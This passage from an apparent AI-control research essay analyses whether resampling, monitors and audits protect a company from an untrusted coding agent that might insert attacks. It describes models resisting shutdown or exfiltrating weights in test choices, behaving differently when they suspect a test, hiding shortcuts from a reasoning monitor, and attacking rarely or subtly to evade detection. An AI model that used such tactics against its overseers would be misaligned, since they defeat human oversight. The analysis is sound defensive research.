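where c and s are positive constants that they fitted to the ten highest values in a small test set. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so Q(n) rises towards 1. Take an invented case in which Q is 0.0001 for one request in 100 and 0.01 for one in 1,000. The exponent has halved, from −4 to −2, and it halves again with each further factor of ten:

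| Number of inputs n | Q(n) | Q(n)⁵, the risk with five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

An agent that shows no worrying behavior in a test of 1,000 tasks might still misbehave more than half the time on a few tasks out of a million. Drawing five samples would still help considerably on those few tasks, though far less than the smaller test suggested. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, and their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time.

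The researchers applied the same method to choices closer to those of an untrusted model. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a health assistant, and asked it questions with two possible actions. One action would give the model power, keep it from being switched off, or move its weights or important information elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 for questions on which no instructions in the small test set had made that action more likely than the other. Changing the standing instructions changes the input, so this is evidence that something like a decision to misbehave varies between inputs. The researchers caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does when it is free to act.

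### Wrong answers that survive fifteen samples

Researchers have counted the inputs on which a model makes the same ordinary mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, questions about science and general knowledge. When a model's most probable answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, the researchers called the mistake a self-consistent error.

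Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of their mistakes. This fits Wang's finding that the accuracies of better models cluster more at the extremes.

A wrong answer that a model gives with probability 0.9 would appear in all fifteen samples only 21% of the time, while one with probability 0.99 would do so 86% of the time. A few extra samples would therefore probably not fix most of the errors that pass this test. The low temperature makes agreement more likely than it would be at a temperature of 1. The test also misses questions to which a model gives a different wrong answer every time. Resampling fails on those too, just as it would if five invoice patches contained five different deliberate vulnerabilities.

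Methods that treat disagreement among samples as a warning also fail to detect self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested one that measures how much the answers differ in meaning. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, it scored 0.88 at telling inconsistent errors from correct answers but 0.46 for self-consistent errors, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A company that ordered an audit only when its samples disagreed would miss the cases in which the model was reliably wrong.

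Self-consistent errors were often specific to one model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The questions were therefore not simply impossible for any model, and asking a different model would often have produced a different answer when asking the same model again would not.

### A model with a reason to be consistent

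None of these models had anything to gain from making the same choice in every sample. Tan's models were making mistakes, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in the incidents it studied. In the replays, no monitor was choosing the safest of several samples, so a model that sometimes stopped lost only progress on its task.

Much of the variation also came from uncertainty that a deliberate attacker might not have. The internal model reached different conclusions about whether its target was real, and GPT-6 Astra about whether it had permission. A model trying to harm its users would already know that the harm was unauthorised, and it might prefer a real target. Its decision might still vary if it were unsure about something else, such as whether it would be caught, but these experiments don't estimate how often that would happen. The p of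 0.45 for Mythos 5 can't be applied to a model with different aims.

A deliberate attacker could also behave differently in the replay. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and attacked much less. They could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that attacks only when it takes its surroundings to be real could be harmless in a hundred simulated replays and then attack in all of the next hundred samples in the company's live service.

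## Can keeping the least suspicious sample select subtler attacks?

With a perfect monitor, resampling can fail only when every sample is an attack. A real monitor sometimes gives an attack a lower suspicion score than a harmless patch. If the company always executes the patch with the lowest score, it may choose the attack that its monitor is worst at recognising.

### An example with an imperfect monitor

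Suppose the monitor gives honest patches scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and attacks scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only attacks score above 0.5, but half of all attacks score below 0.5, where the score doesn't help distinguish them from honest patches. Before executing a patch, the company audits it if its score is above 0.8, and an audit always catches an attack.

If the company draws one patch, the agent attacks with probability p and 80% of attacks score too low to trigger an audit, so the chance of an uncaught attack is 0.8p.

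Now suppose the company draws k patches and keeps the one with the lowest score. It helps to split the scores at 0.5. A patch scores above 0.5 only if it is an attack and falls in the upper half of the attack range, which has probability p/2. It scores below 0.5 with probability 1 − p/2. The patches below 0.5 are a mixture of honest ones (probability 1 − p) and attacks (probability p/2), so the share of attacks among them is

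(p/2) / (1 − p/2) = p/(2 − p)

Below 0.5, both kinds of patch have evenly spread scores, so an attack is neither more nor less likely than an honest patch to have the lowest one. If at least one of the k patches scores below 0.5, the executed patch is an attack with probability p/(2 − p). If all k score above 0.5, which has probability (p/2)ᵏ, they are all attacks and the company is bound to choose one. Together, these two cases give

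P(executed sample is an attack) = p/(2 − p) · (1 − (p/2)ᵏ) + (p/2)ᵏ

An audit still catches the attack if even the lowest score is above 0.8. With five draws, this has probability (0.2p)⁵, which is never more than about 0.0003. Subtracting it gives the chance of an uncaught attack:

| Attack probability p | One draw | Lowest score of five draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
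| 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |

At p = 0.5, five draws reduce uncaught attacks from 40% to 33%. With a perfect monitor, the same five draws would reduce them to about 3%. Drawing more patches hardly helps, because (p/2)ᵏ quickly approaches zero and the risk levels off at p/(2 − p), which is one in three when p = 0.5.

At p = 1, resampling makes the company less safe. The agent attacks as it did before, but the company now picks the least suspicious of five attacks. With one draw, a fifth of the attacks score above 0.8 and the audit catches them. With five draws, the audit catches an attack only if all five score above 0.8, which happens about once in 3,000 tasks. The average score of the selected patch falls from 0.5 to about 0.17.

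The two procedures break even near p = 0.74. Without the small terms, the condition is 1/(2 − p) = 0.8, which gives p = 0.75. Including those terms lowers the value slightly.

### Why the audit threshold matters

In this example, resampling does harm only by selecting attacks that are more likely to avoid the audit. Without audits, keeping the lowest-scoring patch would never increase the risk, because p/(2 − p) is never more than p. The more attacks an audit would catch on a single draw, the more harm resampling does by selecting patches that avoid it.

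Suppose the company can afford to audit every patch that scores above 0.5. No honest patch scores that high, so it never audits an honest one. With one draw, half of the attacks get through, and the risk is p/2. Choosing the lowest-scoring of five patches raises the risk at every value of p above zero. At p = 0.5, for example, the risk rises from 25% to 33%. The company would do better to draw one patch and audit it when the score is high, although at p = 0.5 it would have to pay for audits on a quarter of its tasks. It could also use the four discarded scores to decide when to audit, which the lowest-score rule doesn't do.

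### Redrawing until a patch passes

The threshold rule has a different limit. Suppose the monitor passes an attack with probability a and an honest patch with probability h. Each draw then has three possible outcomes. The company accepts an attack with probability pa, accepts an honest patch with probability (1 − p)h, or rejects the patch and draws again. A rejection leaves everything as it was before, so it has no effect on what the company eventually accepts. Only the two kinds of acceptance matter:

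P(attack | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)h)

The number of draws doesn't appear in the formula. The limit is easier to see in odds. Before any check, the odds that a patch is an attack are p to 1 − p. Acceptance multiplies those odds by a/h only once, no matter how many patches the company rejected first.

With a threshold of 0.2 in the running example, a is 0.2 and h is 0.4, so their ratio is one half and the formula again gives p/(2 − p). Lowering the threshold to 0.01 leaves the ratio unchanged because it reduces a and h by the same factor. At p = 0.5, the company would then need about 67 draws on average instead of about three, and a third of the accepted patches would still be attacks.

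A much better monitor might pass only 1% of attacks and 90% of honest patches. If the company gives the task to a person when no patch passes, its chance of executing an attack is:

| Attack probability p | One draw allowed | Ten draws allowed | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 100% |

With one draw, the risk never exceeds 1%, because the company gives up whenever the patch fails. Each redraw gives the agent another chance to get an attack past the monitor. At p = 1, every patch is an attack, so a company that never gives up will eventually execute one. Limiting the number of draws is therefore a safety measure.

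Resampling doesn't change the share of attacks among accepted patches on any one task, but it can raise that share across a set of tasks. For example, the all-or-nothing policy always attacks on a tenth of inputs. Suppose the monitor passes 10% of attacks and 90% of honest patches. With one draw for each of 1,000 tasks, the company executes about 810 honest patches and 10 attacks, so 1.2% of what it executes is harmful. With up to ten draws, it executes 900 honest patches and 65 attacks, or 6.7%. Without a limit, it executes 900 and 100, or 10%. The share rises because the harmless tasks are finished after a draw or two, so most of the later draws go to tasks on which the agent always attacks.

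### Unit tests as an imperfect monitor

Stroebl and colleagues showed both effects in 2024, using ordinary programming mistakes. Their verifier was a set of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They used two benchmarks of small programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers had written much larger additional test sets. A program that passed the original tests but failed the larger set counted as a false positive. Stroebl's team drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

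Some of the false positives contained simple mistakes. In a task to return the positive numbers from a list, one program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Other false positives failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The less capable a model was, the more of its passing programs were wrong. This limits the accuracy resampling can achieve, because a model that redraws until a program passes can be no more accurate than its passing programs are. For several of the weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not have matched it with any number of draws.

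The researchers then asked how many draws were worth making. They gave a correct program a value of 1, a false positive a penalty of up to 8, and a task with no passing program a value of 0. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the samples in shuffled order. When the penalty was 4, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four of the Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models in that comparison, even though drawing more samples carried no penalty. When the penalty for a false positive was high enough, the best limit was zero draws.

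If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. The best limit on the number of draws is so low because programs that pass on the first draw may meet that threshold, but those that pass on the twentieth may not. The share of false positives rose with the number of draws, which the researchers attribute to differences between tasks. Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The model solved the easy ones within a few draws, and on the remaining hard ones a passing program was more likely to be wrong. The share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

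*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu et al., 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The study grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier had both accepted and rejected an answer. Human experts then rechecked a sample of the accepted answers. They judged 28% to be false positives when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models also rechecked the accepted answers and found far fewer false positives. In the last group, the stricter model flagged 24%. A company that used such a model to check its monitor would underestimate how many bad patches it was accepting.

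A patch that passes on the tenth attempt is more worrying for the company than one that passes on the first, because the nine rejections are evidence about the task, just as a run of attacks was when the monitor was perfect. The monitor may be too strict with this kind of repair, or the agent may attack nearly every time on this task and one attack has finally passed the monitor.

These errors were all accidental, and deliberate ones may pass tests more often. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes an automated search for wrong patches that still pass real software projects' tests. The search found such a patch for 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts.

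### When a better score stops meaning a better output

Best-of-N sampling works like the lowest-score rule, except that it keeps the highest-scoring of N samples. In research, the scores usually come from a reward model, which is trained to rate the quality of outputs. As N grows, the chosen output's score tends to keep rising, but its true quality may level off or fall. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

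Choosing the highest-scoring of N samples can start to make results worse at modest values of N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which results got worse beyond 16 samples, with 25% noise in the preference labels, about as much as human disagreement produces in real data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N sampling suffers from reward hacking when N is large. But a flawed score doesn't always make selection harmful. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a reward model that rates every output too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no damage.

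Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition. Rank all the outputs that a model might produce on an input by their score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u. The expected quality of the best of N is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the weight on each rank. With N = 1, all ranks count equally. With N = 5, half of the weight falls on the top 13% of ranks, and with N = 64, nearly half falls on the top 1%. Average accuracy across all outputs can therefore be a poor guide, because selection depends heavily on a few top ranks that contribute little to the average.

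For the company, Q(u) is the share of harmless patches at each rank, with the least suspicious patches at the top. In the running example with p = 0.5, the most suspicious quarter of patches are all attacks, so Q is 0 there. Q is flat at two thirds over the other three quarters. The first few draws move the choice out of the all-attack quarter, but further draws only move it along the flat part, so they don't reduce the risk.

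Gui and colleagues prove that quality can fall as N grows only if Q decreases somewhere. Whether Q decreases near the top depends on the reward model's errors. An extremely high score can come from a very good output or from a very large error. If large errors are rare enough, as with a bell curve, a good output remains the more likely explanation, and increasing N keeps improving the chosen output. If huge errors are more common, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and the chosen output is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the errors are largest for the worst outputs, even when the errors follow a bell curve.

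This last case fits an agent that hides its attacks, because the monitor would then judge attacks less reliably than honest work. Suppose, on a different scale, that honest patches have an average suspicion score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and attacks have an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The monitor looks good, since a random attack scores higher than a random honest patch 81% of the time. The lowest scores are another matter:

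| Score below | Share of honest patches | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.62% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.13% |

With five draws, the lowest score will usually fall where honest patches are more common than attacks. With thousands of draws, it will often fall below −3, where an attack is more than four times as likely to score as an honest patch. The same monitor can therefore help when k is small and do harm when k is large.

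In real data, Gui and colleagues found that such failures were rare. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 outputs per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of outputs was worse on average than the full set. All six involved writing code, which is what the company's agent does. With one of these reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, drawing two programs worked best, and by 32 draws the share of correct selections had fallen by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, drawing two or more programs gave worse results than drawing one, by up to 17 points.

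The researchers propose using outputs of known quality to find the N at which the curve peaks, and drawing no more samples than that. In the six bad cases, a limit chosen on half of the data and tested on the other half gained about 9 points over always drawing 32. The company could do the same only if it had a collection of known attacks that resembled the agent's. *Whether or Where?* also shows that no finite collection can rule out a failure at larger N, since the problem may lie in a part of the ranking too small to appear in the collection.

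Other remedies don't limit the number of draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the selection more pessimistic while leaving the reward model unchanged. For the company, this might mean raising the suspicion score of any patch that is hard for its monitor to judge. Adding more monitors may help less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

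### How much damage can five draws do?

Selection has a limited effect because the company can execute a certain kind of output only if at least one of the k samples is of that kind. If each sample has probability ε of being one, then

P(executed sample is of that kind) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε

Choosing among five patches can therefore make any rare output at most five times as likely as it would be with one draw. The bound holds for every monitor, even one an attacker designed. If one patch in a million contains a flaw that the monitor rates as especially unsuspicious, the company will execute such a patch at most five times in a million. Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for the reward model. A fault confined to the top fraction δ of its ranking can change average quality by at most a fraction Nδ of its full range, so it has little effect until N approaches 1/δ.

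Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs. The one the reward model scores highest is poor, with a quality of 0.1, and appears once in 200 samples. The average quality of the selected output rises from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight, because the poor output is still too rare to appear often. By Wahi's formula, the average then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and to 0.10 with 1,000, when the poor output is nearly always among the samples and therefore selected.

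The bound is less reassuring when attacks are common. At p = 1, the chance of an attack is already 100%, so resampling changes only which attack the company executes. In the running example, the chance of executing an attack with a score below 0.01 is 1% with one draw and 4.9% with five. Whether this matters depends on how much harm the least suspicious attacks do.

Subtle attacks might do less harm. A patch that exposes every customer's invoices may need large, odd-looking changes, while one that leaks a single invoice may need only a small change. If the agent has to limit the damage to keep the score low, the company benefits from choosing the lowest-scoring patch even when every patch is an attack. But a small change can also do great harm. Removing one condition from a permission check might expose every account, and it would be easier to overlook than a long, clumsy change with a minor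 effect.

The running example shows how much this matters. The table gives the expected harm from uncaught attacks under three assumptions, where s is an attack's suspicion score:

| Harm done by an attack | p = 0.5, one draw | p = 0.5, five draws | p = 1, one draw | p = 1, five draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Equal to s | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Equal to 1 − s | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

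If more suspicious attacks do more harm, five draws cut the expected harm by nearly half at p = 1, even though almost every attack now gets through. But five draws increase the expected harm if subtler attacks do more harm, even at p = 0.5, where fewer attacks get through. The company therefore needs to know how score and harm vary together, because counting uncaught attacks could lead it to the wrong choice in either case.

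### Selection compared with training

Training an agent against a monitor can have a larger effect than selecting among its samples, because training changes what the agent produces. Wahi notes that behaviour too rare to find by sampling can become common across many inputs after training. The agent also stays changed after training ends, whereas a company that stops resampling gets its original agent back.

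Selection can also change the agent if the selected patches are used for training. Suppose the company collects the lowest-scoring patch from each set of five, trains the agent until its single samples follow the same distribution as the collected patches, and repeats the process. The second round is equivalent to choosing from 25 original patches, and the third to choosing from 125. If an attack scores lower than every other patch and starts with a probability of one in a million, the agent would produce it in about 32% of samples after eight rounds, 86% after nine, and nearly all after ten. Real training would not reproduce the selected patches so exactly, but the factor of five can still multiply from round to round.

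Experiments with faulty rewards have produced changes of this size. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a test on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Training against it reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. In another case, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that began with certain stock phrases, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Random errors did much less damage. One model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% without the errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the main danger is errors a model can learn to trigger.

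A model can also learn to stop showing what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task properly. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

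If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

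Choosing from five samples could also produce a fourfold increase, so this run doesn't show that training always has the larger effect. It does show that training changes the model itself, so the change would appear in every later sample without any selection. The amount of training matters, as the number of draws does. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported in 2025 that adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the training reward made agents more capable and better aligned when the optimisation was light.

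Baum (2026) explains in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* why heavier training can push a model towards violations that escape notice. The agent earns a reward for completing its task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. In the simplest case, breaking the rule brings an extra reward g, the monitor detects it with probability d, and the penalty is c. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever g is greater than d × c. With g = 1 and c = 5, training favours obeying as long as the monitor detects more than one violation in five. But training can also teach the agent to avoid detection, and if d falls from 0.3 to 0.1, training favours breaking the rule even though the penalty is the same. Baum argues that a better monitor helps but leaves the incentive in place, so more training can make the agent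 less safe.

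## What is left of the guarantee if the model always attacks?

Choosing among samples protects the company well against some policies and not at all against others. If the company wants to assure its customers that the agent is safe to use, it therefore has to say which policies the assurance covers. A guarantee of this kind has the following form:

for every policy in a stated set, P(the company executes an attack that no audit catches) ≤ ε

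The limit ε applies to a stated period or number of tasks. The set of policies matters as much as the limit, because even a tiny ε is easy to achieve if the set contains only agents that rarely attack.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out a guarantee for a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product code. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, over the whole life of the products. A quarter of the permitted risk, 1 in 40,000, is for harm from an agent that covertly and deliberately works against the company. The code checks have to withstand an agent that writes code at least as well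 as the company's best reviewer and has read the entire review process, but can't alter the systems that run the checks. This is a worked example, and the company would still have to gather most of the evidence.

Other estimates cover a narrower set of policies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents by multiplying a model's measured failure rate by the number of times people will use it. It presents this as a first approximation that assumes independent runs and doesn't model correlated, adaptive or adversarial behaviour. The approximation may be good enough for accidental failures but not for an untrusted model.

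### What the company would have to know about p

Suppose again that the monitor is perfect, so the company executes an attack only if every sample is an attack. The best guarantee it can give then depends on what it knows about the attack probability p:

| What the company knows | Highest possible risk per task, 1 draw | Highest possible risk per task, 5 draws |
|---|---|---|
| p is at most 0.1 on every input | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
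| p is at most 0.1, except on up to 1 in 1,000 inputs | 0.101 | 0.001 |
| p averages 0.1 over all inputs | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |

Knowing only the average doesn't let the company claim any benefit from resampling, because the all-or-nothing policy could have the same average. If the company knows that p is at most L except on a share δ of inputs, the bound is

δ + (1 − δ)·Lᵏ

Drawing more samples reduces Lᵏ but not δ, so no number of draws can bring the bound below δ.

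A strict guarantee needs a limit on p that holds for every input. Suppose the company expects 1,000 tasks and wants less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of executing even one attack. It can do this by keeping the risk on each task below one in ten million. With five draws, p would have to stay below about 0.04 on every task, and with twenty draws, below about 0.45. Twenty draws could therefore make an agent safe to use even if it attacks on nearly half of its samples, provided that its attack rate is never much higher than that on any task.

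Such a limit is hard to establish by measuring p on a few inputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to several small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 samples per request at a temperature of 1, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Many of these probabilities were very low, which is the favourable case for resampling. But rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A low p for one customer's description of the invoice bug therefore doesn't guarantee a low p for the next customer's.

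The company also has to consider which tasks might be exceptions, because the share δ counts every task equally, even though some offer an attacker far more than others. If the exceptions are the tasks where an attack would do the most harm, nearly all of the danger could lie in one task out of a thousand. A worst-case bound therefore has to allow p = 1 on those tasks. All 25 replays of Mythos 5 were harmful, which suggests that such values can occur in practice.

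The same problem affects a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument that an AI research agent is safe because at most a small share of its outputs are bad. They assume that each bad output does as much damage as it could, so the argument works only if serious harm requires many bad outputs. For settings where a few could be disastrous, they suggest generating many candidate actions to reduce the remaining risk. But this would not help if the bad outputs came from an all-or-nothing policy.

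### Why extra samples can still provide evidence

If p = 1 on the invoice task, the company has no harmless patch to choose and gets no warning from disagreement between samples, and executing the lowest-scoring patch only makes an audit less likely. The scores can still be useful if the company uses them to decide when to audit. Each extra patch gives the monitor another chance to notice something. In the running example, where the audit threshold is 0.8, the company catches 20% of attacks if it draws one patch. Suppose it now draws five patches, keeps the first as its candidate, and audits the highest-scoring one if its score is above 0.8. If the audit finds an attack, the company rejects all five and gives the task to a person. At p = 1, the chance that at least one patch triggers an audit is

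1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The same five scores that let almost every attack through under the lowest-score rule now expose two thirds of them. This rule also gives the company a guarantee that doesn't depend on p. The company executes an uncaught attack only if the first patch is an attack that scores below 0.8 and none of the other four triggers an audit:

P(uncaught attack) = 0.8p · (1 − 0.2p)⁴

This is 26% at p = 0.5 and rises to its maximum of 33% at p = 1. The bound is weak, but it holds for every attack probability, including 1.

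Resampling also raises the rate of false alarms. Honest patches never score above 0.5 in the running example, but a real monitor will sometimes give one a high score. If 1% of honest patches score above 0.8, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The company would order nearly five times as many needless audits.

Lowering the threshold while still drawing only one patch would also catch more attacks, but with more false alarms. Suppose the scores of honest patches and attacks follow bell curves of equal width, with 1% of honest patches and 20% of attacks above the original threshold. Lowering the threshold until one draw gives a 4.9% false alarm rate would raise the share of attacks caught to 43%. Five draws at the original threshold catch 67% with the same false alarm rate, so the extra samples are the better choice in this case.

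These figures assume that the scores vary independently between samples. If the agent writes the same attack every time and the monitor gives it the same score every time, four more looks add nothing. There are also cases in between, such as a monitor that can recognise attacks on some tasks but not on others:

| How the monitor flags attacks when p = 1 | Caught with 1 sample | Caught with 5 samples |
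|---|---|---|
| 20% chance for each sample, independently | 20% | 67% |
| 40% chance for each sample on half of tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 46% |
| All samples on a task get the same score | 20% | 20% |

The arithmetic is the same as for attack decisions, with p replaced by the chance that the monitor misses an attack. If the monitor always misses attacks on certain tasks, more samples on those tasks won't help. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar concern about using several automated checking tools. If all the tools miss the same faults, together they catch no more than one tool would, so the company needs evidence about whether the faults they miss overlap.

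When the company uses samples to replace one another, resampling therefore helps only if the attack decision varies. When it uses them as evidence, resampling can help even if the model always attacks, as long as the attacks differ in ways that affect the monitor's scores.

### Would the company soon catch an agent that always attacks?

An agent that attacks constantly gives the company many chances to catch it. If the company catches each attack with probability c, independently of the others, the chance that it catches none of n attacks is

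(1 − c)ⁿ

With c = 20%, an agent that attacks on every task has only a 1.2% chance of completing 20 tasks unnoticed. The all-or-nothing policy therefore seems a poor choice for an attacker.

But a policy can be all-or-nothing without producing many attacks. Suppose the agent always attacks on 3 particular tasks out of 10,000 and behaves perfectly on the rest. If these are tasks on which a harmful change looks much like a normal repair, the monitor may catch each attack only 5% of the time:

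| | Attacks on every task | Attacks on 3 of 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 20 in the first 20 tasks | 3 |
| Chance of catching each attack | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of catching none of them | 1.2% | 86% |
| Same, with an audit based on the highest of five independent scores | practically 0 | 46% |

Basing the audit on five scores nearly halves the rare attacker's chance of escape, but that chance is still close to one in two. With a 1% false alarm rate per honest patch, the company would also order about 490 needless audits over the 10,000 tasks, instead of about 100.

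An agent that attacks on every task can still do damage before the company catches it. At a 20% catch rate, an average of four attacks get through before the first catch. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many successful attacks it would take to cause serious harm. If it would take 20, the chance that all 20 go uncaught is 1.2%. If one is enough, the first attack has an 80% chance of succeeding, and the company would have to catch 99% of attacks to bring that down to 1%. Buhl and colleagues limit their argument to low-stakes settings for this reason.

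Consistent attacks on rare inputs are therefore the hard case. Replacing the patch doesn't help because p = 1 on those inputs, and the company has few opportunities to catch an attack. Testing in advance is also unlikely to reveal the problem. A trial of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the same mix has a 74% chance of including no dangerous tasks. Even if the agent doesn't recognise the trial as a test, the company has only about a 1.5% chance of catching an attack during it. Ordinary training may also leave such behaviour in place. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that training minimises average error, so a model can still produce very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs.

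*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient way to look for rare failures. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most severe behaviour, and searches among similar prompts for something worse. By repeating this, the researchers could estimate the probability of extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The method suits response length because prompts that produce somewhat longer responses can lead the search to prompts that produce extremely long ones. An agent that behaves perfectly until it meets a particular kind of task may show no intermediate behaviour to guide the search.

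An **inspection game** is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and another party that may gain by breaking the rules, such as a state that has signed an arms treaty. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes it from quality control, where faults are accidental and there is no strategic adversary. Suppose the company can run only one audit for two tasks, the agent can see when the audit has been used, and the agent would lose as much if caught as it would gain from a successful attack. If the company always audits the first task, the agent can wait and safely attack on the second. By a formula in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the company should audit the first task with probability 1/3 and otherwise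 save the audit for the second. This reduces the agent's average gain to 1/3 of the gain from a successful attack, even if the agent knows the probability. Violations also tend to concentrate where the violator gains most, as *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) notes. A guarantee should assume that the agent knows how the checks work, because otherwise it fails once the agent finds out.

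### What has to happen after a catch

Catching an attack reduces the risk from later ones only if the company responds to it. Suppose the agent attacks on 20 tasks and the company catches 20% of the attacks. If the company only discards the attacks it catches, about 16 get through. If it suspends the agent after the first catch, only about four do. It can then search the agent's earlier patches for those four, though it can't undo harm they have already done.

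Barrett and colleagues require all of these steps. After a confirmed catch, their company suspends the agent, removes everything it has contributed since the last verified version of the code, and rechecks that work before using it. The company also audits every product already shipped with the agent's code and recalls products if necessary.

Their plan puts the main checks before the company accepts the code, because an attack that enters the product could do harm before anyone notices it. If the company changes the model, the software around it or its permissions during the three months that the guarantee covers, the agent may only propose code until it passes the checks again. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that suspending the agent does nothing about code in products that customers already have. They count whatever the audits and the robots' physical safety limits might miss as remaining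 risk.

Some safety cases explicitly allow for the time a response takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses one month as a placeholder for how long a developer might need to notice a growing risk and reduce it. Even a shorter delay could matter to the company. If its agent attacks on all 20 tasks it completes each week, leaving it running for a week while an engineer investigates the first catch allows another 20 attacks.

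The suspension should also cover copies of the same model in other departments, because separate runs might coordinate without communicating, as Buhl and colleagues warn.

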